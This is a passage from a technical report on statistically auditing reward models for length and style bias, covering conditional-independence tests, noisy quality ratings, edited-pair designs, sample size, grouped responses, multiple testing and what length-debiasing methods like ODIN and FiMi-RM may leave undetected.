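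Rounding quality to a few grades avoids the theorem, but the test is then for independence given the grade rather than given quality. Suppose score and length are both exactly proportional to quality. Within any grade, the better responses are both longer and higher-scoring, so the correlation between length and score is 1 however narrow the grade is. A permutation test within grades would correctly reject independence given the grade, even though the score depends only on quality.

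### How regression errors create false positives

He and colleagues looked for the cause of the false positives that researchers often see with KCI on ordinary data. Write $\Delta_r(Q)$ and $\Delta_L(Q)$ for the errors of the two regressions at quality $Q$. If score and length are conditionally independent and their kernels are ordinary products, the expected statistic is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W(Q,Q')\,\Delta_r(Q)\,\Delta_r(Q')\,\Delta_L(Q)\,\Delta_L(Q')\big],$$

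where $Q$ and $Q'$ are the qualities of two random responses. The errors usually change smoothly with quality, so two responses of similar quality have similar errors and the expectation is positive. Adding test responses doesn't reduce this bias, but it does lower the rejection threshold, which is proportional to $1/n$. With fixed, imperfect regressions, a large enough test set will almost always reject a sound reward model.

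Their main simulation had one conditioning variable, $Q$, and two others equal to $\cos Q$ and $e^Q$ plus a little noise. Under the alternative, the correlation between the two noise terms was $\sin(\beta Q)$, which changes sign as $Q$ varies. The GCM could not detect this. KCI could, but its power depended strongly on the bandwidth of the kernel for $Q$. A wide kernel averages positive and negative correlations, while a narrow one leaves too few pairs of samples that count as similar. Earlier work had reused the kernel from one of the regressions, which can be a poor choice because the dependence may vary much faster with $Q$ than the variables' conditional means do.

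He and colleagues instead chose the bandwidth that maximised the ratio of the statistic to its estimated standard deviation on the training data. This raised the power but could also raise the false positive rate. With 200 training points and 200 test points, the false positive rate rose sharply for some bandwidths, and the method tended to select those bandwidths because the shared regression errors looked like a signal. With 1,000 training points and the same number of test points, the false positive rate stayed under control at every bandwidth.

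A second simulation used a conditioning variable with three coordinates, 200 training points and a nominal level of 5%:

| Coordinates used | False positive rate | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same one for both regressions and the dependence | 21% | 0% |
| A different one for each | 10% | 8% |

An audit with a single quality rating resembles the first row, since both regressions use the same number.

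The conclusion can also change with the quality of the regression alone. He and colleagues tested whether a full photograph of a face contains information about the person's age that the same photograph with one region masked does not. With a pretrained network as the regression, the p-values stayed above 5%. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region.

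Fitting the regressions on separate data from the test does not solve this problem, as He and colleagues emphasise. Ridge regression, for example, flattens the fitted curves for score and length against quality. If both rise with quality, both predictions will be too low for the best responses and too high for the worst. The products of the errors are then positive for both groups, even if the two regressions share no training data.

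SplitKCI, the method of Pogodin and colleagues, removes part of the bias. It splits the training data for one of the two regressions, say the one for the score, in half and fits a curve to each half. When it compares responses $i$ and $j$, it subtracts the first curve's prediction from $i$ and the second curve's from $j$. The random errors of the two curves are independent, so they no longer reinforce each other. Each curve is fitted to only half the data, but accuracy improves so slowly with more data that the reduction in bias usually outweighs the loss of accuracy. SplitKCI does not remove the flattening caused by ridge regression.

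Pogodin and colleagues also suggest using extra data for the other regression, which needs only length and quality. This helps less in an audit than in fields such as genetics, because quality ratings are scarce, while lengths and scores are very easy to obtain.

In simulations, SplitKCI had fewer false positives than KCI but missed slightly more real dependence. Its false positive rate still exceeded the 5% level in some settings with little training data. Another experiment used real car insurance data to test whether prices were related to living in a minority neighbourhood after accounting for the driver's risk. When prices were shuffled within each of 20 risk groups to check the false positive rate, both kernel tests rejected conditional independence about 5% of the time. On the original data, both rejected it in all four US states.

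### Noisy measures of quality

All these tests condition on a measurement of quality, which is never perfect in an audit. Suppose a human rating is $M=Q+\text{noise}$. Responses with the same rating will still differ in quality, and the better ones will tend to have higher reward scores. If better responses are also longer, score and length will be correlated at a fixed rating, even if length has no effect on the reward model's score.

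The size of this effect depends on the reliability $\lambda$, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences in quality. If score and length are independent given true quality, their partial correlation given the rating is

$$\frac{\rho_{rQ}\,\rho_{LQ}\,(1-\lambda)}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda\rho_{rQ}^2)(1-\lambda\rho_{LQ}^2)}},$$

where $\rho_{rQ}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of score and length with true quality. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, score and length have a correlation of 0.32 before any adjustment. The next table gives what remains afterwards:

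| Reliability of the rating | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 |

The last two rows are realistic for difficult subjects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with the same rubric, and single-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30. If raters' errors were independent, averaging ratings from 21 raters, each with a reliability of 0.3, would give a reliability of 0.9. But according to interviews, the psychiatrists disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would not necessarily bring the result closer to a single true quality.

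A rejection after adjusting for noisy ratings is therefore weak evidence of a fault. An auditor with repeated ratings can estimate $\lambda$ and roughly how much correlation would remain with a sound reward model. If better answers tend to be longer, independent noise leaves a positive correlation under this model, so a negative correlation would be harder to attribute to noise.

Correctness labels for maths problems have little noise, but they are coarse. Two correct solutions can differ in clarity, and if clearer solutions are shorter, a sound reward model will favour shorter correct solutions.

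Judge scores create a different problem, because a judge's errors may depend on the feature. Suppose a judge adds a point for every extra hundred words, and a reward model trained on its choices has learned to do the same. At any fixed judge score, the reward is constant, so the test finds no dependence on length and misses the bias. A sound reward model that ignored length would look worse than the biased one. It would appear to penalise length, because longer responses have lower true quality than shorter ones with the same judge score.

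### Changing the feature and nothing else

Instead of adjusting for quality, the auditor can try to hold it fixed by editing. An edited pair consists of two versions of one response that differ only in the feature, like the plain and hedged answers in the audit by Fein and colleagues. If $Y(1)$ is the version with the feature and $Y(0)$ the version without it, the average treatment effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,Y(1))-r(x,Y(0))\big].$$

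When the auditor sets the feature, the test needs no quality rating or regression. The impossibility theorem also does not apply, because the auditor knows how the feature is distributed at every level of quality.

It is hard to change one feature of a response without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses and found that it also corrected typos without being asked. They therefore rewrote each response twice, with the second rewrite restoring the feature's original value. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, since both had GPT-4o's spelling corrections.

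One test used film reviews to measure the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should not affect the score. Typos were added only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did its second, which began with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is correctly zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos were added, while the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of averages moved steadily further from zero.

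For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewrites than with a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their evidence supports this only for the average effect of making a response longer or shorter. An auditor would need versions at three or more lengths to find a hump like the one in example A, and would need to examine the individual differences in reward as well as their average to find opposite effects on different prompts.

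The double rewrite also assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward and the feature's effect are additive. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but changing length may not. A language model has to leave something out to shorten an answer and add something to lengthen it, and whether the additions are useful affects quality.

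Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, address this by changing length with filler, repeated sentences, paraphrases and formatting, then using a classifier to discard versions whose meaning has changed. They create several such versions for each pair of responses, and label the pair as length-biased if the reward model's preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons. They also make pairs of similar length but different content, and train the reward model on both kinds.

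Two answers with the same meaning can still differ in quality. Most readers would prefer an answer without filler and repetition, so a sound reward model should score a padded version lower, and equal scores could indicate a preference for length. Changing other features can also change quality. Removing a hedge improves an answer that is certainly right but makes a doubtful one misleading, and editing a response to agree with a user's mistake makes it wrong. Bold type and bullet points are easier to change without affecting quality, at least in answers that don't need a list.

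Human raters can check whether an edit preserved quality by scoring both versions without knowing which is which. Random noise in these ratings does less harm than in a conditional test, because the auditor only needs the average difference in rating between the versions, and independent errors cancel out as the number of pairs grows.

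## Sample size, grouped responses and repeated testing

How many edited pairs are enough depends on the smallest difference in score that the auditor wants to detect. If that difference is $\delta$ and the differences between the two versions have a standard deviation of $s$, a test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}\approx 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

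pairs from different prompts. The 1.96 is the threshold for a 5% test and the 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. With $s=1$ point, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes 785 pairs, and detecting 0.05 points takes four times as many.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of this formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. In an example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeated grading by a judge can also reduce this gap, but it can't reduce the variation between prompts.

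### Why the pattern matters

For a table of lengths and scores, the number of responses needed also depends on the shape of the dependence and on how well the test matches it. The figures below are large-sample approximations for 80% power at the 5% significance level. They assume independent responses, Gaussian scores, and lengths spread evenly over their range. Each effect is sized so that a test designed for it needs about 800 responses.

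| Effect of length on score | Matched test | Straight-line test | Test of averages in ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, correlation 0.1 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Symmetric hump explaining 1% of variance | 800 | never | 1,600 |
| Standard deviation 15% larger in the longer half | 800 | never | never |
| Longest 1% score one standard deviation lower | 800 | 27,000 | 17,000 |

The ten-bin test needs twice as many responses as the straight-line test to detect a steady rise, because it can also detect a hump. The sample size given for detecting a change in spread is too low if the scores have heavy tails. With a kurtosis of 6 instead of the Gaussian value of 3, the matched test needs about 2,000 responses.

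An effect confined to the longest 1% of responses is hard to find because most responses in the last of the ten bins are unaffected. The drop of one standard deviation lowers that bin's average by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Even the matched test relies on only eight long responses out of 800, so one or two unusual scores could determine the result.

The auditor can fix this by deliberately sampling long responses. With 50 responses from the longest 1% and 50 others, the auditor has 80% power to detect a drop of 0.56 standard deviations. Choosing responses by length doesn't invalidate the test, because if score and length are independent, scores have the same distribution at every length. But it changes the correlation and the correlation ratio, so the auditor has to reweight the responses before reporting either for the original collection.

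### Published comparisons of power

Simulations by statisticians show the same trade-off between specialised and general tests. Chatterjee compared five tests on six patterns, running 500 simulations of 100 observations for each pattern. The new rank coefficient did best on a W shape and a sine wave. It did worse than the other tests on a straight line, a circle and a change in spread. These three patterns are closer to what an auditor would expect of a reward model.

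Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, also ran 500 simulations for each of eight patterns and found that the maximal information coefficient, a measure based on mutual information in a grid of bins, was sometimes less powerful than the Pearson correlation, notably for straight lines. They recommended distance correlation for general use. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) only partly supports this recommendation. After tuning each method, it found that distance correlation and HSIC were better than newer grid-based measures at detecting straight lines but worse for most of the other patterns.

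The largest recent comparison is *Deep-testing* (Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou, 2026), which trained neural networks to distinguish dependent from independent samples and compared them with 19 existing tests. For each sample size from 30 to 400, it simulated 1,000 samples from each of 20 patterns, including lines, parabolas, wedges and spirals. With 100 observations, the average power was 0.86 for the best network, 0.82 for the best existing test and 0.80 for a test based on mutual information. The network also had the highest average power on six patterns not seen in training. But for straight lines, the Spearman and Kendall correlations tended to be more powerful than any of the networks.

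These averages are a poor guide to how many responses an audit needs. The simulated dependence was strong enough for the best network to detect it 98% of the time with 400 observations, while detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 800 responses even with the ideal test. The averages also include shapes, such as spirals and hearts, that nobody expects in a plot of reward against length.

### Simulating the smallest effect that matters

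A more reliable way to plan an audit is to simulate it from a small pilot:

1. Decide on the smallest effect that would matter. For example, a bonus of 0.2 points for answers of 200 to 400 words gives them a 55% preference over otherwise equal answers under the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Draw whole prompts from the pilot at random, with replacement, until the table has the planned size.
3. Shuffle the scores among the responses to each prompt, which removes any existing dependence within prompts.
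4. Add the chosen effect to the shuffled scores. For a change in spread, multiply each score's deviation from its prompt average by a factor that depends on length.
5. Run the planned test, including any correction for multiple tests, and record whether it rejects independence.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 500 times. The share of rejections estimates the power, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points when the power is 80%.

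If the power is too low, the auditor can add prompts or change the test before running the full audit. The auditor can also check the false positive rate by running the simulation without step 4.

### Grouped responses

Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, so they carry less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. The intraclass correlation $c_r$ measures this similarity as the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of an average score is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

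$$1+(m-1)\,c_r .$$

The design effect is the factor by which correlation among responses to the same prompt increases the variance of the average score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For 500 prompts with 64 responses each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 32.5, so the 32,000 scores carry about as much information about the average as 985 independent scores.

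Collecting more responses to the same prompts adds little information. With 8 responses per prompt instead of 64, the 4,000 scores would be equivalent to 889 independent scores, and the effective sample size could not exceed 1,000 however many responses were collected for these 500 prompts. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the effective sample size.

Grouping can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.171, so its 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and its published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, 2,400 responses are equivalent to 407 independent ones. Miller studied a reading benchmark with many questions per passage and found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard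 error.

A prompt that raises all its scores by the same amount does not affect comparisons within prompts. *Who Gets Named* put every prompt to every model, so the grouping made comparisons between models more precise. The number of prompts still matters if the effect of length varies between them. Suppose that the slope has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across prompts and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, with length measured in within-prompt standard deviations. The standard error of the average slope is about 0.011 for 500 prompts with 64 responses each, but 0.006 for 4,000 prompts with 8 each, although both designs have 32,000 responses.

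### Shuffling within prompts

An ordinary permutation test shuffles scores across the whole table. This is invalid when both length and score are similar within prompts. Let $c_L$ be the intraclass correlation for length, and suppose that length and score are in fact independent. The variance of their sample covariance is then larger than for independent responses by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\,c_L\,c_r ,$$

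which is 16.75 for 64 responses per prompt if both intraclass correlations are 0.5. Free shuffling breaks up the groups, so the shuffled covariances vary much less than the real one does from audit to audit. A nominal 5% test of the correlation would reject about 63% of the time.

The factor is 1 if either intraclass correlation is zero. This fits the simulations in *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015), where free shuffling of Gaussian data kept the false positive rate at 5% unless both variables were similar within groups. They also analysed brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, cortical thickness or area seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index in four small regions. None was significant when the shuffles preserved the family structure.

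To keep the permutation test valid, the auditor shuffles each prompt's scores only among that prompt's own responses. After each of the $B$ shuffles, the auditor recomputes the statistic $T$ from the whole table, refitting any curve that $T$ uses. If $b$ of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original $T$, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, as before.

If several language models wrote the responses, the auditor should shuffle within each combination of prompt and model. Otherwise, a model that writes longer and better answers than the others could cause a rejection on its own.

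The choice of $T$ determines which patterns the test can detect. If $T$ is the improvement in fit from adding a shared curve to the prompt constants, the test would detect a hump that most prompts have in common, but not opposite slopes that cancel. If $T$ is the sum of HSIC values computed separately for each prompt, the test can detect opposite slopes, because HSIC is never negative. But this sum is much less sensitive to a shared pattern. With 500 prompts, its random variation relative to the signal is about 22 times that of a single HSIC computed from all the responses together.

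Whatever $T$ is, this test cannot detect dependence that exists only between prompts, such as higher scores for prompts that draw longer answers. It also cannot detect dependence on a feature that is constant within each prompt, such as the language of the question, because shuffling within a prompt changes nothing. For such a feature, the auditor can average the scores for each prompt and shuffle the averages between prompts. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) describes another option, exchanging whole groups, which works only between groups of the same size.

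Edited pairs need a similar precaution if the auditor edits several responses to each prompt. A randomization test swaps the labels within pairs, which reverses the sign of each swapped pair's score difference. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) includes a cluster version of this test, which reverses all the signs in a group together, such as those for the pairs from one prompt.

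### A hundred tests at once

An audit of ten reward models and ten features has 100 pairs to test. If the reward is independent of the feature in every pair and the tests are independent of each other, an average of five tests will be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of at most $0.0005$. A permutation p-value from $B$ shuffles can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so the auditor needs at least 1,999 shuffles. With exactly 1,999, a single shuffled value as large as the real one prevents a rejection. With 9,999, the test can still reject with up to four such values.

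Some software divides $b$ by $B$ without adding 1 to each, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is dangerous with many tests. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had an effect, and no multiple-testing correction could remove them. In an audit of 100 independent pairs with 999 shuffles each, the chance of at least one zero is about 10%.

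At the stricter level, the formula at the start of this section becomes $(3.48+0.84)^2s^2/\delta^2$, so the sample has to be 2.4 times as large for the same power.

Two alternatives are less conservative. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer pairs. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the rejected pairs. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/100$, then rejects the pairs with the $k$ smallest p-values. This suits a first screening, where the auditor will check the rejected pairs on new prompts.

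The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran. If each pair gets a test of the average, one of the spread and an HSIC test, there are 300 tests, and testing different kinds of prompt separately adds more. The software package *evalci* (2026) applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to all pairwise comparisons between models so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

Even after correction for multiple testing, the choice of test affects which results are selected. Chatterjee applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to tests on the activity of 4,381 yeast genes measured at 23 points in time. The rank coefficient selected 586 genes, of which 215 were missed by all four competing tests. The missed genes that were inspected oscillated clearly. Genes selected only by the competing tests tended to show slight trends or changes in spread.

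### Memory and computing time

A kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of responses. At 8 bytes per entry, the length and score matrices for 20,000 responses take 3.2 GB each. The running time also grows with the square of the number of responses. In Chatterjee's 2019 timings on 10,000 observations with 200 shuffles, distance correlation took 89 seconds and HSIC took 861. At that speed, HSIC would need about ten days to test 100 pairs of variables with 1,999 shuffles each, though newer hardware would be much faster. Chatterjee's coefficient took 0.01 seconds because its large-sample formula needs no shuffles.

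Computing HSIC separately for each prompt avoids the large matrices. For 500 prompts with 64 responses each, the length matrices take 16 MB in total, while a single matrix covering all 32,000 responses takes 8.2 GB.

Zhang, Filippi and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, compared three approximations for larger tables:

- The block method divides the responses into small blocks, computes HSIC in each and averages the results.
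- The Nyström method describes each response by its similarity to a small set of reference points.
- Random Fourier features replace each length and each score with a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies. The statistic is then the sum of the squared covariances between the two lists.

With 200 random features, each list for 20,000 responses takes 32 MB. All three methods take time roughly proportional to the number of responses if the block or list size is fixed.

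The approximations lose some power. On a simple linear example with small samples, the Nyström and random-feature tests needed more observations than exact HSIC. In a harder example, one variable had 100 dimensions and the dependence was nonlinear. With 500,000 observations, random features detected the dependence in all 100 trials, the Nyström method missed it in about 80% of them, and the block method detected it even less often. A single length and a single score are much easier to approximate. But a test with finitely many random features uses only a finite number of covariances, so its statistic can be zero even when the variables are dependent.

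### Reporting a result that is not significant

A test may be non-significant because the sample was too small. With 200 independent responses, a test of the Pearson correlation detects a true correlation of 0.1 only 29% of the time. If the sample correlation is 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, so the data are compatible both with no linear relation and with one large enough to matter.

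Very large samples have the opposite problem. With a million independent responses, a correlation of 0.003 has a p-value below 0.01, although it explains less than a thousandth of a percent of the variance. Ranking reward models by p-value would therefore put the models with the most data first. *Copula Correlation* (2013) gives the same warning about tests of independence in general.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that calculating power from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value, and reports the minimum detectable effect instead. For 500 edited pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the minimum detectable effect is 0.13 points at 80% power.

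To show that dependence is small, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the dependence is at least as large as some tolerance $\varepsilon$, and rejecting it is evidence that the dependence is smaller. Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, develops such a test for binned data. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of responses in length bin $i$ and score bin $j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the separate shares. With $J$ length bins and $K$ score bins, one of the two distances in the paper is

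$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{JK}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j}-1\Big)^2},$$

which is the typical relative error from assuming independence. The simpler version of the test rejects when $d+1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of $d$. The left-hand side is also worth reporting by itself, as an approximate 95% upper limit on the dependence.

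For five length bins and five score bins of equal size, Ostrovski calculated the smallest tolerance that a bootstrap version can establish with 90% power when length and score are truly independent:

| Independent responses | Smallest tolerance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

For bins of equal size, a small value of $d$ corresponds to about the same mutual information as a Gaussian correlation of that size. Showing that dependence is below the equivalent of a correlation of 0.05 therefore takes about 10,000 independent responses, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many. The test can't rule out patterns finer than its bins. It can also wrongly declare approximate independence too often when some bins are nearly empty. In simulations with a nominal level of 5%, the bootstrap version did so up to 11% of the time for tables of this size. A version based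 on the absolute differences $p_{ij}-p_iq_j$ stayed at or below 6%.

An auditor who wants to show that a dependence is large enough to matter needs a different test. Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, argue that variables are rarely exactly independent, so they test whether distance correlation exceeds a threshold. (They define distance correlation as the square of the one used here, so their threshold of 0.01 corresponds to 0.1 in this report.) They also report the largest threshold at which the test rejects. Ordinary shuffling can't provide the null distribution, because it produces tables with no dependence and this test needs tables with dependence at the threshold.

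For most audits, the clearest effect size is a difference in points, such as the average score at 300 words minus the average at 100 words for the same prompt. The auditor can get an interval for this difference by drawing whole prompts with replacement, refitting the curve and recording the difference each time. Copies of the same prompt have to stay in the same fold during any cross-fitting, or the curve will be tested on responses used to fit it. Intervals for measures that can't be negative, such as distance correlation, are less reliable near zero because the distribution of the estimate is no longer approximately Gaussian there.

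The auditor has to fix the tolerance before seeing the scores. If it is 0.2 points in either direction, an interval from −0.05 to 0.12 shows that the difference is too small to matter. So does an interval from 0.05 to 0.12, even though it excludes zero and is therefore statistically significant. An interval from 0.25 to 0.40 shows a difference that matters, while one from −0.10 to 0.35 is inconclusive, so the auditor needs more prompts. The auditor can report a change in spread the same way, using the ratio of the standard deviations at two lengths and a tolerance such as 0.9 to 1.1.

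## What debiased reward models may still contain

Few debiasing papers set a tolerance for the remaining effect in advance or give an interval for it. They usually report a correlation, an accuracy or a win rate before and after the correction, and each of these can improve while another form of dependence remains. An auditor can use the quantity that training penalises to work out what dependence could remain even if the penalty fell to zero, but someone still has to test whether a particular reward model has it.

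### Straight lines

A length penalty subtracts a constant times the length from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha L .$$

Shinoda and colleagues used a length penalty of $\alpha=0.001$ per character, a value from earlier work, so a thousand extra characters lower the reward by 1 point. The relative size of this penalty varies widely between reward models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that good responses outscored bad ones by an average of 10.68 points for Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B), 2.81 points for Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 and 0.005 points for the old DeBERTa model. One point is about a tenth of the gap for the first model, over a third for the second and 200 times the gap for the third.

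Subtracting a straight line can turn a reward that levels off as the feature increases into one that peaks at the bend, as in example C. It doesn't change how much the reward varies at each value of the feature.

RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers to the same prompts, gives an idea of how much such penalties achieve. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as bold type. In the Easy split the right answer has the richer style, and in the Hard split the wrong one does. A reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on both. Shinoda and colleagues tested three corrections on two reward models (accuracy in %):

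| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | −20.4 |
| FsfairX, neurons suppressed | 89.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
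| GRM, neurons suppressed | 86.2 | 47.6 | 38.6 |

The length penalty removed about two fifths of the difference for FsfairX and one fifth for GRM. The local regression by Huang and colleagues almost balanced GRM but left FsfairX with a strong preference for plain answers.

A reward model can be equally accurate on RM-Bench's Easy and Hard splits and still have a nonlinear style bias. Suppose it adds a point to long plain answers and nothing to the other two styles. The Easy split averages three style pairings. The bonus helps the right answer when it is long and plain and the wrong one is short, hurts it when the wrong one is long and plain, and has no effect when neither is. The Hard split also has one pairing of each kind, so the two accuracies can match. Reporting accuracy separately for all nine style combinations in RM-Bench would reveal the bias.

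*Patterning in Practice* estimates how each training pair affects the loss on each of these splits, then reweights the pairs to make the reward model worse on Easy and better on Hard. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, leaving a 17-point gap. A finer target, which also separated subjects such as chat and code, left a 29-point gap but did better overall. *Patterning in Practice* sets no condition on length itself, so length and formatting could still have opposite effects that partly cancel in the averages.

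ODIN reduces length bias through training instead of subtraction. It gives the reward model two output layers, one for length and one for quality, and trains their sum to predict the human choices. A penalty pushes the Pearson correlation between length and the quality output towards zero. Developers then discard the length output.

Under this design, the quality output can still depend nonlinearly on length. If the human choices favour length as in example C, the length output can supply the straight line, and the quality output can keep the curved remainder without penalty. Zhao and colleagues plotted binned average rewards for their ODIN model and found the curve less flat than their own method's, but they did not quantify the difference.

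### A fitted curve

Zhao and colleagues call their method FiMi-RM. It trains an ordinary reward model for 480 steps, fits a small network $\hat r(L)$ to the scores for 240 steps, and then alternates between the two models for the last 218. On its turns in this final stage, the reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\big|\rho\big(r,\hat r(L)\big)\big| ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual preference loss and the fitted curve stays fixed.

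The alternation is necessary because a reward can be uncorrelated with one curve and still follow another. The curve from example C has values 1, 2, 2 and 2. Average rewards of 0, 1, 0 and −1 at the same four lengths have zero correlation with it but still depend on length. The network can fit this new pattern on its next turn, and the penalty applies again. When Zhao and colleagues left out the alternation, the length-controlled win rate for best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval was 71.16% instead of 72.59%.

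If training succeeded completely, no function of length would correlate with the reward. The best possible result is therefore mean independence, where the average reward is the same at every length. Example B would still pass, because the covariance between a function of length and the reward depends only on the average reward at each length.

Before that point, the spread affects the penalty because the correlation divides by the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose short and long answers are equally common and have average rewards of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The correlation is 0.45. Doubling the spread within each group lowers it to 0.24 without changing either average. This is an improvement if the extra spread reflects quality, since length then matters less by comparison. The preference loss discourages spread that is only noise, but the method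 doesn't check whether the extra spread reflects quality or noise.

The main published test compares accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer response with accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one (in %):

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer chosen | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter chosen | Gemma2-9B, longer chosen | Gemma2-9B, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
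| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

For the Qwen model, the gap shrank from 23.8 points to 7.9, while with ODIN it was still 19.1. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.14% to 69.75%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost on pairs where the preferred response is longer had come from a shortcut, since a model that ranked purely by length would get all of those pairs right.

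That is probably true of much of it, but an unbiased model need not be equally accurate on pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and people pick the better response 80% of the time. They then choose the longer response in 56% of pairs, close to the 58% in this dataset. A perfect judge of quality, with no length bias, would agree with 86% of the choices for longer responses but only 73% of those for shorter ones, a gap of 13 points, because human errors make up a larger share of the second group. A gap of 8 points, or 3 for the Gemma model, could therefore mean a slight bias towards length, no bias, or a slight overcorrection.

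A reward model can be equally accurate whether people chose the longer or the shorter response and still favor medium length. Suppose half the pairs match a short response with a medium one, half match a medium response with a long one, and the reward model always prefers the medium one. If the human choices are unrelated to length, the model is right on half the pairs where people chose the longer response and half the pairs where they chose the shorter one, even though length decides all of its preferences.

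FiMi-RM should remove such a hump from the average, but there is little evidence that fitting a curve improves selection. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the network with a straight line $aL+b$. Correlation with that line has the same magnitude as correlation with length, so this variant just penalises the Pearson correlation, as ODIN does. Its length-controlled win rate was 71.67%, compared with 72.59% for the network and 68.25% for the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 72% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the difference between the line and the network could easily be chance. A polynomial did worse than no correction, at 67.11%. Zhao and colleagues don't report the two accuracies for the straight-line variant, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.

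Three other kinds of dependence could remain in the FiMi-RM model:

- The penalty uses batches that mix prompts, so differences between prompts can offset a preference within them. This is the problem that Fein and colleagues found with local regression.
- The scatter plots of reward against length stop at about 300 tokens. They would show a gross change in spread within that range, but Zhao and colleagues don't measure it.
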